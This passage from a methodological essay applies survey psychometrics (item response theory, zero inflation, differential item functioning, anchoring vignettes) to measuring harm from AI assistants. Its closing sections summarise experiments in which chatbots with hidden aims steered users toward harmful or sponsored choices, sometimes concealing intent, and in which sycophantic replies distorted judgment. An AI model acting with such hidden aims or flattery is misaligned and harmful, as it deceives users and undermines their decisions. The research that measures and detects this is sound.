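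Stover and colleagues show how these checks shrink an item pool. They started with answers from 925 people and removed 100 who answered too fast to have read the questions. Of the 51 depression items, 14 had too much in common with another item, nine fitted the model poorly, and three worked differently for men and women. Experts reviewed the flagged items and decided to keep "I felt sad" and "I felt depressed" despite their poor fit, because a depression bank would be odd without them.

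One of the rejected items was "I felt like I needed help for my depression." It fit poorly, and the experts objected that it assumed people recognized their symptoms as depression. By the same reasoning, "I realized the assistant was manipulating me" doesn't belong in a bank about pressure, because a user could feel a lot of pressure without drawing that conclusion.

The opposite fault is a bank whose items are too similar. Four PROMIS depression items have slopes above 4, which Reise takes to mean that they almost restate the trait. Slopes that high make a score precise, but a very narrow measure may predict broader outcomes poorly, such as whether a user made decisions they later regretted.

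### When most people answer "never"

The standard estimation method assumes that θ follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Health complaints in the general population often don't, and harms from AI assistants probably won't either. Reise and colleagues analyzed eight PROMIS depression items answered by 3,000 US adults, of whom 540 (18%) answered "never" to all eight. The share could be much higher for items about pressure from an assistant.

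Mixing many unaffected people with a few affected ones makes slopes too steep, for the same reason that money losses and quarrels appeared related in the earlier example. All the items separate the two groups, so they look like excellent measures of a single trait. The slopes become more inflated as the sample includes more unaffected people, so a developer could make a harm questionnaire look better by recruiting more people with nothing to report.

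According to *Item Response Modeling of Clinical Instruments With Filter Questions* (2024), questionnaires often produce excess zeros when they ask first whether a symptom occurred and then how bad it was, especially among people who aren't patients.

Zero-inflated models deal with this by assuming two kinds of respondent. *Latent variable models for multivariate dyadic data with zero inflation* (2021), a study of help exchanged within families, describes one group that always answers zero and another whose answers follow an ordinary IRT model. If the first group is a share π of the sample, then

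P(all "never") = π + (1 − π) × P(all "never" in the second group)

Suppose 70% of users answer "never" to every item, and the model implies that 25% of the second group would do so in a typical week. Then π is 60%, and the remaining 10% are people who could have felt pressure but happened not to that week.

The 25% is an unobserved figure that depends on the distribution the researchers assume for the second group. If that figure were 40%, the same data would give an estimate of 50% for π. The size of the "always never" group is therefore much less certain than the raw answers.

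Other versions estimate both how susceptible each person is to a problem and how severe it is when they have it. *Symptom Presence and Symptom Severity as Unique Indicators of Psychopathology* (2022) applies models of this type and warns that ignoring the excess zeros can bias the estimates. The distinction could be useful for assistants, because an update that reduces the number of people who feel any pressure could produce the same average score as one that makes the pressure milder for those who still feel it.

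Researchers can also separate the presence of a symptom from its severity after calibration. *A comprehensive assessment of patient reported symptom burden*, a study of people starting treatment for hepatitis C, found that scores on eight PROMIS measures clustered at the lowest possible value. Its analysis used one equation for whether patients had a symptom and another for how severe it was.

None of these models can separate users who never asked for advice from those who asked and were not pressured, or from those who were steered and didn't notice. A question about use can identify the first group, but telling the other two apart requires logs or an experiment. Psychiatric researchers often call the "always zero" group non-cases, but for manipulation "reported none" would be a safer name, because the group may include users who were steered without noticing.

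A good fit also doesn't establish how far apart people are. Reise and colleagues compared the graded response model with a log-logistic model, whose scale starts at zero, for no symptoms, and has no upper limit. The two fit the data equally well because one scale is the exponential of the other. Steps from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are equal in the graded response model, but they become steps from 1 to 2.7 and from 7.4 to 20 in the log-logistic model. A claim that an update "halved average harm" could be true on one scale and false on the other, so developers need a reason other than fit for choosing a scale.

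### Finding enough affected people

Estimating high thresholds requires people with high trait levels. About 3% of a general sample would answer "often" to the invented item, so a sample of 1,000 would include only about 30 people from whom to estimate the top threshold.

PROMIS addressed this problem by recruiting an extra 967 people with chronic pain through the website of the American Chronic Pain Association. For its sleep items, it surveyed 1,259 people from the general population, along with 734 people who said they had a sleep problem and 259 patients from sleep clinics. The last two groups made up 44% of the sample, far more than a small random sample could guarantee.

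Recruiting people whose conversation logs contain repeated urging would be better than recruiting from support groups for people harmed by chatbots, because items calibrated on support group members might work differently for users who are less sure what happened. Randomly assigning participants to a mildly pushy assistant would also produce a range of trait levels, though there would be ethical limits on how pushy it could be.

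Researchers can estimate slopes and thresholds from a sample enriched with affected people, then set the scale's zero point at the average of a separate representative sample, so that the extra affected people don't shift it. Mixing very different groups can also distort the slopes, so it makes sense to restrict both samples to people who asked an assistant for advice during the recall period.

### "Not applicable"

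This restriction won't remove every question that doesn't apply. Some users still won't have turned down any suggestions, and scoring them as "never" on the question about persistence would distort the calibration. Suppose 40% of users turned nothing down, and 30% of the rest report persistence. Scoring the first group as "never" would lower the reported rate from 30% to 18%, and the model's estimates of the item's thresholds would be too high, as if the item described a rarer and more serious experience.

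IRT can estimate θ from whichever items a person answered, but the estimate is less precise when some are missing. With ten items like the invented one, the standard error at θ = 1 is 0.29. If four of them don't apply, it rises to 0.38.

The estimate can be trusted only if, given a user's other answers, the reason for a missing answer is unrelated to pressure. Some users may turn nothing down because they find it hard to refuse, and then the missing answers come disproportionately from the people of most interest. The FDA encourages developers to collect the reasons for missing answers. A follow-up question could offer "I agreed with its suggestions", "It made none" and "I didn't feel able to refuse", the last of which is itself evidence of pressure.

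### Linking new questions to old ones

Items about AI assistants will become outdated faster than items about pain. A question that assumes typed conversations may make little sense to someone whose assistant talks aloud or books travel on its own. If developers replace the whole questionnaire, they can no longer compare results across years.

The usual solution is to keep some old items unchanged as anchors and ask them alongside the new ones. Quinn, Thissen and colleagues (2014) did this for the children's banks in *Using item response theory to enrich and expand the PROMIS®*, calibrating old and new items together on 3,048 children and adding 22 of 28 candidate items. They had little success in extending the range of the physical functioning banks, which is another sign that it can be hard to write items for parts of a scale that existing items don't reach.

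Researchers can also calibrate the new sample separately and then compare the anchors' thresholds. Suppose three anchors had first thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 in the first year, and 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1 in the second. Each calibration sets its own sample's average to zero, so a uniform drop of 0.4 means the second sample's average is 0.4 higher on the old scale. Adding 0.4 to every new score puts both years on the same scale. If two anchors drop by 0.4 and the third rises by 0.4, the third has probably changed in meaning and shouldn't serve as an anchor.

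For AI harms, this procedure can't distinguish a change in the assistants from a change in how users perceive them. If all the anchors become easier to agree with by the same amount, assistants could have become pushier, or news coverage could have taught users to recognize pressure they would have overlooked a year earlier. The calculation treats both as a rise in felt pressure. That may correctly describe users' feelings, but it isn't evidence that the assistants changed.

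Excess zeros also make linking harder. Reise and colleagues warn that slopes can differ between samples merely because one contains more unaffected people. If a free assistant brings in millions of casual users between the two surveys, unchanged items may appear to measure pressure better than before.

### Questions written by language models

Replacing items regularly is a lot of work, so developers are likely to ask language models to draft new ones, as the Social Sycophancy Scale's developers did. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) uses IRT to compare how many dimensions human-written and AI-written tests measure and how much information they give at different trait levels.

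These comparisons are sensible, but machine-written items could do well on them by repeating each other. A model asked for 30 questions about pressure may return the same few ideas in different words. Answers to these questions would correlate strongly, making the slopes look steep and the items look informative. The check for local independence should catch many of these duplicates, but it can't detect an experience that no item covers. To find such gaps, developers need to compare the draft items with what users described in interviews.

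A fair trial would mix human-written and machine-written items in one questionnaire, without telling reviewers or respondents which were which. Both sets should go through the same cognitive interviews, and the answers should come from people, because a model's simulated answers would show only what it predicts users would report. A company also has a conflict of interest if its own model drafts the questions about harm from its assistant. Publishing the rejected drafts alongside the final items would let outsiders see what the company left out.

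## Testing whether questions work the same way for different groups

An item bank makes scores comparable only if its items work the same way for everyone. Suppose English and German speakers have equally flattering assistants, but the German translation of "It flattered me" uses a milder word. More German speakers would agree with the item, and their assistants would look worse. This is differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when people from different groups answer an item differently despite having the same level of the latent trait.

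The groups could also really differ. If German speakers' assistants did flatter them more, more of them would agree even with a perfect translation. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review ways to separate the two explanations. They note that DIF alone doesn't make an item unfair, but it is a reason to examine the item more closely.

The FDA wants developers to prevent differences in how groups read an item where they can, by including all the relevant groups in interviews and testing. It suggests statistical tests for differential item functioning (DIF) when interviews or other data indicate that these differences remain.

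### Detecting DIF with logistic regression

A common test uses this equation:

logit P = β0 + β1θ + β2G + β3θG

P is the probability of agreeing with the item, and logit P is the natural logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P). θ is how much flattery the person has experienced, and G is 0 for English speakers and 1 for German speakers. If β2 and β3 are both zero, English and German speakers who have experienced the same amount of flattery are equally likely to agree with the item.

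Suppose β0 = −1, β1 = 1.5, β2 = 0.7 and β3 = 0, and take an English speaker and a German speaker who have had the same amount of flattery, both at θ = 0. Logit P is −1 for the English speaker, a 27% probability of agreeing, and −0.3 for the German speaker, a 43% probability. The German speaker's odds of agreeing are about twice as high (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0).

To detect DIF, researchers have to compare people at the same θ. The percentages alone aren't enough. Even without DIF, a German speaker at θ = 0.47 would also agree 43% of the time, because that person really has experienced more flattery.

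In this example the DIF is uniform, meaning the gap in log-odds is the same at every level of θ. If β3 isn't zero, the gap changes with θ and the DIF is non-uniform. For instance, the German word might be so broad that people use it for any friendliness. People who had experienced little flattery would then be more likely to agree with the question, but it would distinguish less well between a little flattery and a lot.

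| θ | English speakers | German speakers, uniform DIF (β3 = 0) | German speakers, non-uniform DIF (β3 = −0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8% | 14% | 25% |
| 0 | 27% | 43% | 43% |
| 1 | 62% | 77% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 94% | 79% |

Researchers compare three models. The first predicts the answer from the score alone, the second adds the group, and the third adds the interaction between the two. If adding the group improves the fit by more than chance would, there is evidence of uniform DIF. If adding the interaction does, the DIF is non-uniform. *No impact of Asian ethnicity on EORTC QLQ-C30 scores* tested 24 items of a cancer questionnaire this way.

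Researchers cannot observe θ directly, so they substitute either the total score or an estimate from item response theory. In *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010) recommend using at least 200 people per group and leaving the item under test in the total score. Studies have found that including the item makes detection more accurate, even though it looks circular.

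The Mantel–Haenszel test doesn't use the equation. Researchers sort people into bands with similar total scores, compare the groups' odds of agreeing within each band, and combine the results into one odds ratio. If 30 of 100 English speakers and 46 of 100 German speakers in a band agree, the German speakers' odds of agreeing are about twice as high, so the odds ratio for that band is about 2. The method is simple, but it can miss non-uniform DIF because opposite gaps in different bands cancel out.

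In an IRT likelihood-ratio test, researchers fit the item response model twice, first with the item's slope and thresholds set equal in both groups, then with them allowed to differ. If the second version fits clearly better, the item has DIF. The test works for yes/no items and, under the graded response model, for items with ordered answers.

All three tests assume that the questions all reflect one trait, and they match people on that trait, so they work much better for a measure of felt pressure than for a list of unrelated harms.

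### Anchor items

Testing for DIF is circular, because the estimate of θ comes from the same items that may have DIF. To get around this, researchers use anchor items, as they do when linking one year's questionnaire to the next. Here they assume that the anchor items work identically in both groups.

Choosing the wrong anchor distorts the results for the other items. In an example from Wallin and Huang, the first three of five items work the same way in both groups, and the other two attract extra agreement from the second group. If a researcher picks the fifth item as the anchor, the results change as follows.

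| | Items 1, 2 and 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Second group's average θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group difference in log-odds | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Estimate with item 5 as anchor | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

The three sound items now appear to have DIF, the worst item appears sound, and the second group appears to have more of the trait. Both rows fit the answers equally well, so collecting more answers to the same items wouldn't help choose between them.

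When nobody knows which items are free of DIF, researchers usually assume that most of them are. In the example, the median difference across the five items is zero, so a method that treats the median as "no DIF" gets the right result, but that result depends on the assumption. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) describes detecting DIF as an ill-posed problem unless researchers make such an assumption.

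Researchers make the same assumption, less visibly, when they match people on total scores. Scott and colleagues explain that the estimated log-odds differences then add up to roughly zero across a scale, so real DIF in one item creates apparent DIF in the opposite direction in others. On a two-item scale, such as the excitement part of the Social Sycophancy Scale, one item with real DIF makes both items appear to have it, and researchers can't tell from the results which one is at fault. On longer scales, they can remove the items with the most apparent DIF from the matching score, test again, and repeat.

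*Psychometric properties of the PROMIS-57 questionnaire, Norwegian version* shows that using anchors can change which items are flagged for DIF. When researchers compared Norwegian with American answers using two or three anchors, they found DIF in one item about pain. Without anchors, they found it in an item about anxiety instead, and only against one of two American samples. They concluded that neither result was important.

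### How large a difference matters

In a large enough sample, even a trivial difference between groups is statistically significant, so researchers also set a minimum size for the difference. They don't agree on what it should be. Many use the change in pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much better the model predicts answers once it includes the respondent's group. According to Scott and colleagues, differential item functioning (DIF) counts as moderate from a change of 0.13 under one widely used rule and from 0.035 under another. PROMIS typically uses 0.02, according to the *Proceedings of the 4th Annual PROMIS® Health Organization Conference*. Other researchers look for an odds ratio above 2 or below 0.5.

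These rules can conflict, as they do for the flattery item. Its odds ratio of 2.01 is just large enough to count. But if the two language groups were equally large and had the same normal distribution of θ, the change in pseudo-R² would be only about 0.015, too small to count even under the PROMIS rule. A company could pick whichever rule its questionnaire passed, so developers should announce the rule before they see the data.

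Trying many reasonable combinations of analysis choices also helps. *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function* tested 35 new items on 3,601 people in the United States, Germany and Argentina, using 272 analyses that each combined these choices differently. Four items had consistent DIF between languages, but the effect on total scores was negligible. After correction for DIF, Argentines still scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than Americans and Germans.

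### What to do with a flagged item

The statistics don't show why an item works differently. Cognitive interviews can uncover a bad translation or an unfamiliar situation. Reviewers can suggest causes, although Scott and colleagues note that in education, reviewers' suggestions have seldom matched the statistical results. DIF also doesn't show which group is answering accurately. For example, German speakers might agree more often with "It flattered me" because the German wording is better.

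Researchers should then check how differences on individual items affect the total score. If one group is 3 percentage points more likely than another to say yes to each of ten yes/no items at the same θ, its average total is 0.3 points higher, even though the difference on each item is small. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, but they still matter to anyone who interprets the items separately.

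When an item works differently across groups, researchers can reword it, drop it, or keep it with separate slopes and thresholds for each group. Dropping it is easy but can remove content the scale needs. If "It flattered me" is the only item about praise, the scale no longer covers praise without it, and a cleaner comparison between languages may not justify that loss. Using separate parameters preserves the content, but the item then contributes less to comparing the groups.

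### Groups that matter for AI harms

Health researchers routinely test whether questions work the same way for people of different sexes, ages, education levels and languages. For AI assistants, people's use of the product and what they have heard about it may matter as much. The reasons in the table are plausible guesses that researchers would need to test.

| Groups to compare | Item at risk | Why equal experience could lead to different answers |
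|---|---|---|
| Languages and cultures | "It flattered me" | Words for flattery differ in how negative they are, and norms of politeness differ |
| Younger and older users | "I felt pressure to keep talking" | People who grew up with notifications may not count a prompt to continue as pressure |
| New and experienced users | "It agreed with me too readily" | Experienced users may spot agreement sooner, or be so used to it that they don't mention it |
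| Users with different purposes | "It returned to an option I had turned down" | A programmer thinks of a code suggestion, while someone asking about a divorce thinks of something far more personal |
| Companion users and others | "It acted as if it needed me" | Companion users may have asked for exactly this and regard it as affection |
| People who have and haven't read about sycophancy | "It praised ordinary ideas" | News coverage gives readers a name for the behavior and a reason to look for it |

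Researchers can only test for differences they have recorded, so a harm survey should ask about purpose of use and news exposure as well as age. One regression can include several of these characteristics at once. An item might work normally for older people and for companion users, but not for older companion users. Other methods infer unrecorded groups from patterns in the answers. Wallin and Huang caution that such a group may only reflect an unusual distribution of the trait, and that outside information is needed to identify its members.

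There is little evidence so far on scales about AI. The closest example is the Human–AI Trust Scale, which Sun, Liu and colleagues developed in China and the United States (*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, 2025). Its 22 items include "The AI is deceptive" and "The AI behaves in an underhanded manner", which come close to asking about manipulation. The researchers tested measurement invariance, the factor-analysis counterpart of the absence of DIF, with 1,426 new participants. The items were related to their factors equally strongly in both countries, but some intercepts differed, so Chinese and American users with equal trust gave different answers to those items.

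The researchers let these intercepts vary between the countries, a standard solution that gives partial invariance. They then conclude more broadly that the scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups." Comparing the two countries' raw averages on that basis would be a mistake. The American participants were also about ten years older on average and came from a different survey panel, so some of the difference between countries may come from age or recruitment rather than culture.

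Trust also varied widely with how people used AI. Sun and colleagues sorted participants into six profiles, one of which combined high trust with high perceived risk. With each step up in using AI for emotional support, the odds of being in this group rather than the moderate one were 2.55 times as high. Testing invariance between people who do and don't use AI for emotional support would help show whether the difference is entirely in trust or partly in how they read the items.

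### Comparing assistants and comparing years

A survey that compares two assistants also depends on its items working the same way for both. The item "It brought up something I had told it before" describes a mild annoyance if the assistant remembers only one conversation, but it could describe something much more intrusive if the assistant has a year of memory.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) examined whether an assistant's apparent national origin affects its influence, using the same trust items for assistants named DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for one part of the scale and 0.95 for the other. Both values are high, but alpha can't show whether people understood "reliable" the same way for both assistants. They might take it to mean accurate for one and free of government influence for the other.

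Randomly assigning people to assistants removes part of the problem. The two groups then have similar mixes of ages, languages and attitudes, so DIF between those kinds of people affects both averages about equally. Random assignment doesn't help if an assistant changes how its users understand the questions. For example, after a month of constant praise, someone may need stronger praise before they call it flattery.

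Comparisons between years lack random assignment, so a change in scores may partly reflect a change in how users understand the questions. The word "sycophancy" may be obscure to most users one year and familiar the next, and "the assistant" may come to mean software that sends emails and makes purchases. When one person's standards or understanding of a question change in this way, it is called response shift. Yankouskaya and colleagues propose using their trust scale, PT-LLM-8, to monitor changes in trust over time, but a developer would first have to test whether its items work the same way across years.

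Tests across years work like tests across languages, with the year as the group. They can show that "It agreed with me too readily" has become easier to endorse relative to the other items, but not that all the items have become easier to endorse at once.

### When a group overlooks everything

DIF tests have the same limitation for any two groups, and it is serious for AI harms. Suppose companion users receive as much flattery as other people but tend not to notice it, which lowers their log-odds of agreeing with each of five items by 1. For simplicity, assume all five items have a slope of 1.

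| | Group difference in log-odds on each item | Companion users' average θ |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | Same as other users |
| What the analysis shows | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 lower than other users |

No item has apparent DIF, and companion users appear to have experienced a standard deviation less flattery. The same answers could arise if they had experienced just as much flattery as the other group but found every item harder to endorse. Wallin and Huang show algebraically that subtracting the same amount from everyone's θ in one group has exactly the same effect as making every item harder for that group to endorse. When slopes differ, the two match exactly only if the shift on each item is proportional to its slope, but a roughly even shift would still be hard to detect.

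The problem gets worse if the group reports one item accurately. Suppose companion users overlook the behavior in the first four items but notice the behavior in the fifth, which is the assistant refusing to let them end a conversation. The true differences are −1, −1, −1, −1 and 0. Under a method that assumes most items are sound, the first four would appear normal and the fifth would show DIF of +1. A developer who then dropped the fifth item would remove the only one that companion users answered accurately.

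This pattern is more likely with AI harms than with most symptoms, because failing to notice flattery would affect a person's answers to every item about it. Differences in how bad a problem must be before people report it could have the same result. *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health*, a study from Indonesia, explains that poor people may tolerate more and so report better health than rich people with an equally severe problem. The economist Amartya Sen described an extreme case in 2002. People in Kerala had some of the longest lives in India and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, which had poor medical care, reported some of the least. Comparing the answers with life expectancy revealed the problem, which no analysis of the answers alone could have done.

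### Vignettes that every group rates

One way to detect whether groups apply different standards is to have everyone rate the same examples. King, Murray and colleagues proposed doing this with anchoring vignettes in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of invented people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves.

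Thune, Falk Erhag and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, used the method with 2,944 Swedes aged 60 to 85. Participants first rated their own health from "very poor" to "very good". They then rated four characters, ranging from one full of energy and free of pain to one who has severe pain every day and needs help at home. The characters had the same sex as the participant and names typical of the participant's generation, and participants were asked to imagine them as being their own age. The names and ages matter because, in earlier work that the paper describes, people overstated their own health when the character's name suggested someone older.

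For AI assistants, the vignettes could be short conversations, such as one with mild flattery and one with heavy flattery. Suppose two users both call their own assistant "a little" flattering.

| | Own assistant | Mild vignette | Heavy vignette | Adjusted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | A little | A little | A lot | Level with the mild vignette |
| User B | A little | Not at all | A little | Level with the heavy vignette |

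The same answer now means different things, because user B has a higher threshold for calling something flattery. With four vignettes, a person can rank level with one, between two, or beyond either end, which gives nine possible positions. This simple adjustment works only for people who put the vignettes in the expected order, so Thune and colleagues relied mainly on a statistical model that includes everyone and estimates how each group uses the answer scale.

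Adjusting for how people rate vignettes can change a study's conclusions. In an earlier study that Thune and colleagues summarize, women rated their health more favorably than men, and older people rated theirs less favorably than younger people. Both differences disappeared after this adjustment.

The method depends on two assumptions. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of the trait. *Response consistency* means that people judge themselves by the same standard they apply to the characters in the vignettes. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions for mobility and cognition in eight countries in Africa and Asia, and neither held between countries. People who have had a health problem may also rate vignettes about it differently, according to *Reporting heterogeneity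 in the associations between personality and health problems*. Similarly, someone harmed by a chatbot may see more danger in a mildly flattering conversation than other people do.

Response consistency is especially doubtful for flattery, since people who easily recognize it in a stranger's conversation may miss it in their own. Vignettes can show that a group has a different standard, but not that its members fail to notice what happens to them. If companion users rated the vignettes like everyone else but overlooked flattery from their own assistants, the vignettes would wrongly suggest that no correction was necessary.

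Ratings of the same conversation are more useful for comparing years. If people in 2028 rate a conversation from 2026 as more flattering than people did in 2026, standards have changed, even if answers to every item in the questionnaire have shifted by the same amount.

### Matching people on transcripts

To find out whether a group fails to notice flattery, researchers need a measure of it that doesn't come from the users. Trained reviewers could score each participant's conversation log for unwarranted praise and agreement, without knowing which group the participant belongs to. The score, L, then replaces θ in the regression:

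logit P = β0 + β1L + β2G + β3LG

If companion users were less likely to agree with each item than other users with equally flattering logs, β2 would be negative for every item. The ordinary analysis would treat the same answers as a real difference in flattery. Researchers could also use the logs to choose anchors, by picking items on which both groups' answers match the logs equally well.

The transcript scores need checking too. Reviewers may miss flattery in a language or subculture they don't know, and a language model used as a reviewer may score English better than German. If reviewers scored German logs too low, German speakers with accurate reports would appear to exaggerate. Bilingual reviewers could help detect this by scoring translated copies of the same conversations.

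For items about feelings, a negative β2 could also reflect a real difference between the groups rather than a flaw in the question. Two people can receive the same flattery while only one feels pressured by it, and a transcript can't show that the other is mistaken. For "I felt pressured", researchers should therefore investigate a group difference at equal L in interviews rather than automatically correct the scores.

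## Controlled experiments: reports compared with measured influence

Reviewers can tell from a conversation log how flattering an assistant was, but not how the flattery affected the user. An experiment can measure both. Researchers randomly assign participants to either a manipulative or sycophantic assistant or an ordinary one. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so if their beliefs or choices end up differing by more than chance would explain, the assistant caused the difference. Researchers can then ask participants what they noticed and compare the answers with which assistant each person used and how the groups differed.

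However, an experiment measures influence on a group, not on each person in it. If 60% of people choose a product when an assistant pushes it and 25% choose it without a push, the push changed the choices of about 35 people in every hundred, but nobody can tell which of the 60 who chose the product would have chosen it anyway.

### Agents with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical problems to solve with an AI agent. Some were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as handling a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had secret instructions to steer people toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological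 tactics, such as urgency and guilt. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial problems** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| People who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| People who mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
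| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| People who found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| People who mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Most people found the manipulative agents helpful, and few mentioned an ulterior motive. But the researchers asked for overall impressions and didn't ask directly whether the agent had a hidden aim, so anyone who suspected one but didn't write it down was counted as not noticing. The groups were also small. The 28.9% is 11 out of 38 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 45%.

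Manipulation had almost the same effect on financial and emotional decisions. After subtracting the rate of harmful shifts with the neutral agent, the effect was 31 to 33 percentage points for financial problems and 29 to 30 for emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people are easier to sway on financial decisions because more of those decisions shifted, but more of them also shifted harmfully with the neutral agent. Remarks about ulterior motives were less than half as common for emotional problems (7 of 78 people, against 16 of 76), so relying on them would wrongly suggest that the emotional advice was much less manipulative.

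The list of tactics didn't make the agent more influential, although in the financial problems the agent drew 11 remarks with the list and 5 without it. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, heavy-handed tactics made people more suspicious without changing more of their decisions.

### Asking people directly

A direct question should identify more of the people who noticed something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 e-book readers such a question after each had picked a book they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. One chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of its users chose one. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and 61.2% of its users did. Only 22.3% of the persuasive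 chatbot's users said they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. About 80% of the books that these users named as promoted were sponsored.

The results also give a rough idea of how often people report bias when a chatbot isn't trying to persuade them. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. With the neutral chatbot, the average score was 3.6% overall and 37.6% among people who reported bias, so about 10% must have reported it (3.6 / 37.6).

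The question therefore has a sensitivity of about 22% and a specificity of about 90% as a test for whether a chatbot had instructions to persuade. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% of people still chose sponsored books, but only 14.6% reported bias, hardly more than the 10% who did so with a neutral chatbot that had no instructions to persuade. The true specificity may be higher, because the neutral chatbot listed sponsored books first, so some of the 10% were right to report bias.

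This experiment measured steering, which isn't necessarily harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. People who had used the persuasive chatbot were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

### Attempts and effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a public policy question, an investment choice or a choice between two food supplements. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They gave another version the same goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards slanted the same way. The researchers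 measured beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, then gave people a chance to act on them, for instance by donating part of their bonus.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the replies from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of those from the other version. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's policy beliefs or actions. In finance and health, the version told to manipulate did better than the other version on one belief measure in each domain, but not on actions. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to end with less change in the intended direction. This is a correlation, and the model may have used those tactics when people were already resisting.

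Suppose a user in this study accurately reported that the model tried to frighten them, but their opinion didn't change. Whether a harm measure should count that report depends on the measure's purpose. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails, because it tries to bypass a person's reasoning. On that view, the report correctly identifies a harm, but it would be a false positive in a measure of changed decisions. The measure's developers have to decide which harm they are measuring before anyone can estimate sensitivity, because that decision determines who counts as affected.

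Participants also rated their general impressions of the model, such as whether it seemed knowledgeable, objective, repetitive or helpful. These ratings don't measure whether they felt pressured or steered. The paper compares the ratings between topics rather than between the two versions of the model, so they don't show whether people thought less of the one that was told to manipulate. People found the model least helpful and most repetitive on health, where it was also least persuasive, so if anything, better impressions went with more influence.

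### Flattery that people prefer

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, including the quarrel experiment, with 2,405 participants in total. In all three, flattery made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.

Participants' own quarrels were ambiguous, but another of the experiments comes closer to showing that flattery caused errors of judgment. Cheng and colleagues had 804 people imagine themselves in a written dilemma where Reddit users had judged the main character to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either flattered them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. On seven-point scales, those who read the flattering reply rated themselves about two points more in the right and one and a half points less willing to make amends. They also rated the reply's quality higher. Reddit users can be wrong, but the flattering reply moved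 people away from an outside judgment.

The flattering model was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. This difference makes "Did it give any reason why the other person might be right?" a promising question for users. Nobody has yet asked participants this question in such an experiment, although answering it would take only a few seconds.

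*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people about flattery protects them. All 2,610 participants talked to the same flattering model about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. All three banners said that the chatbot was AI. Two added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

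Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The fuller warnings lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but didn't reliably reduce people's belief that they were in the right or make them more willing to repair the conflict. People also felt just as understood and cared for as without a label.

The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The fuller warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the change in objectivity is statistically significant, but the changes are nearly the same size. The confidence intervals for the sense of being right include reductions of up to 0.20, above the 0.15 that the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment does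 rule out a large protective effect.

A questionnaire that counts distrust as a sign of protection would still overstate how well these labels protect users. A company could add a banner, find that its users were slightly more skeptical, and report an improvement even though the flattery influenced them almost as much as before.

### Why turn-by-turn warnings did better

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, found a much larger effect with more detailed warnings. They had 488 people seek advice from an agent that was secretly promoting a harmful aim, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the agent's third reply, DISARM interrupted the chat to warn that the agent could be manipulative, and it tagged the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the problematic phrase,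 how the tactic might be working on them and what hidden aim it might serve.

People's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the agent's aim on a 100-point scale without the warnings and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the warnings also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7 against 4.3) and were less inclined to act on it (3.2 against 4.2).

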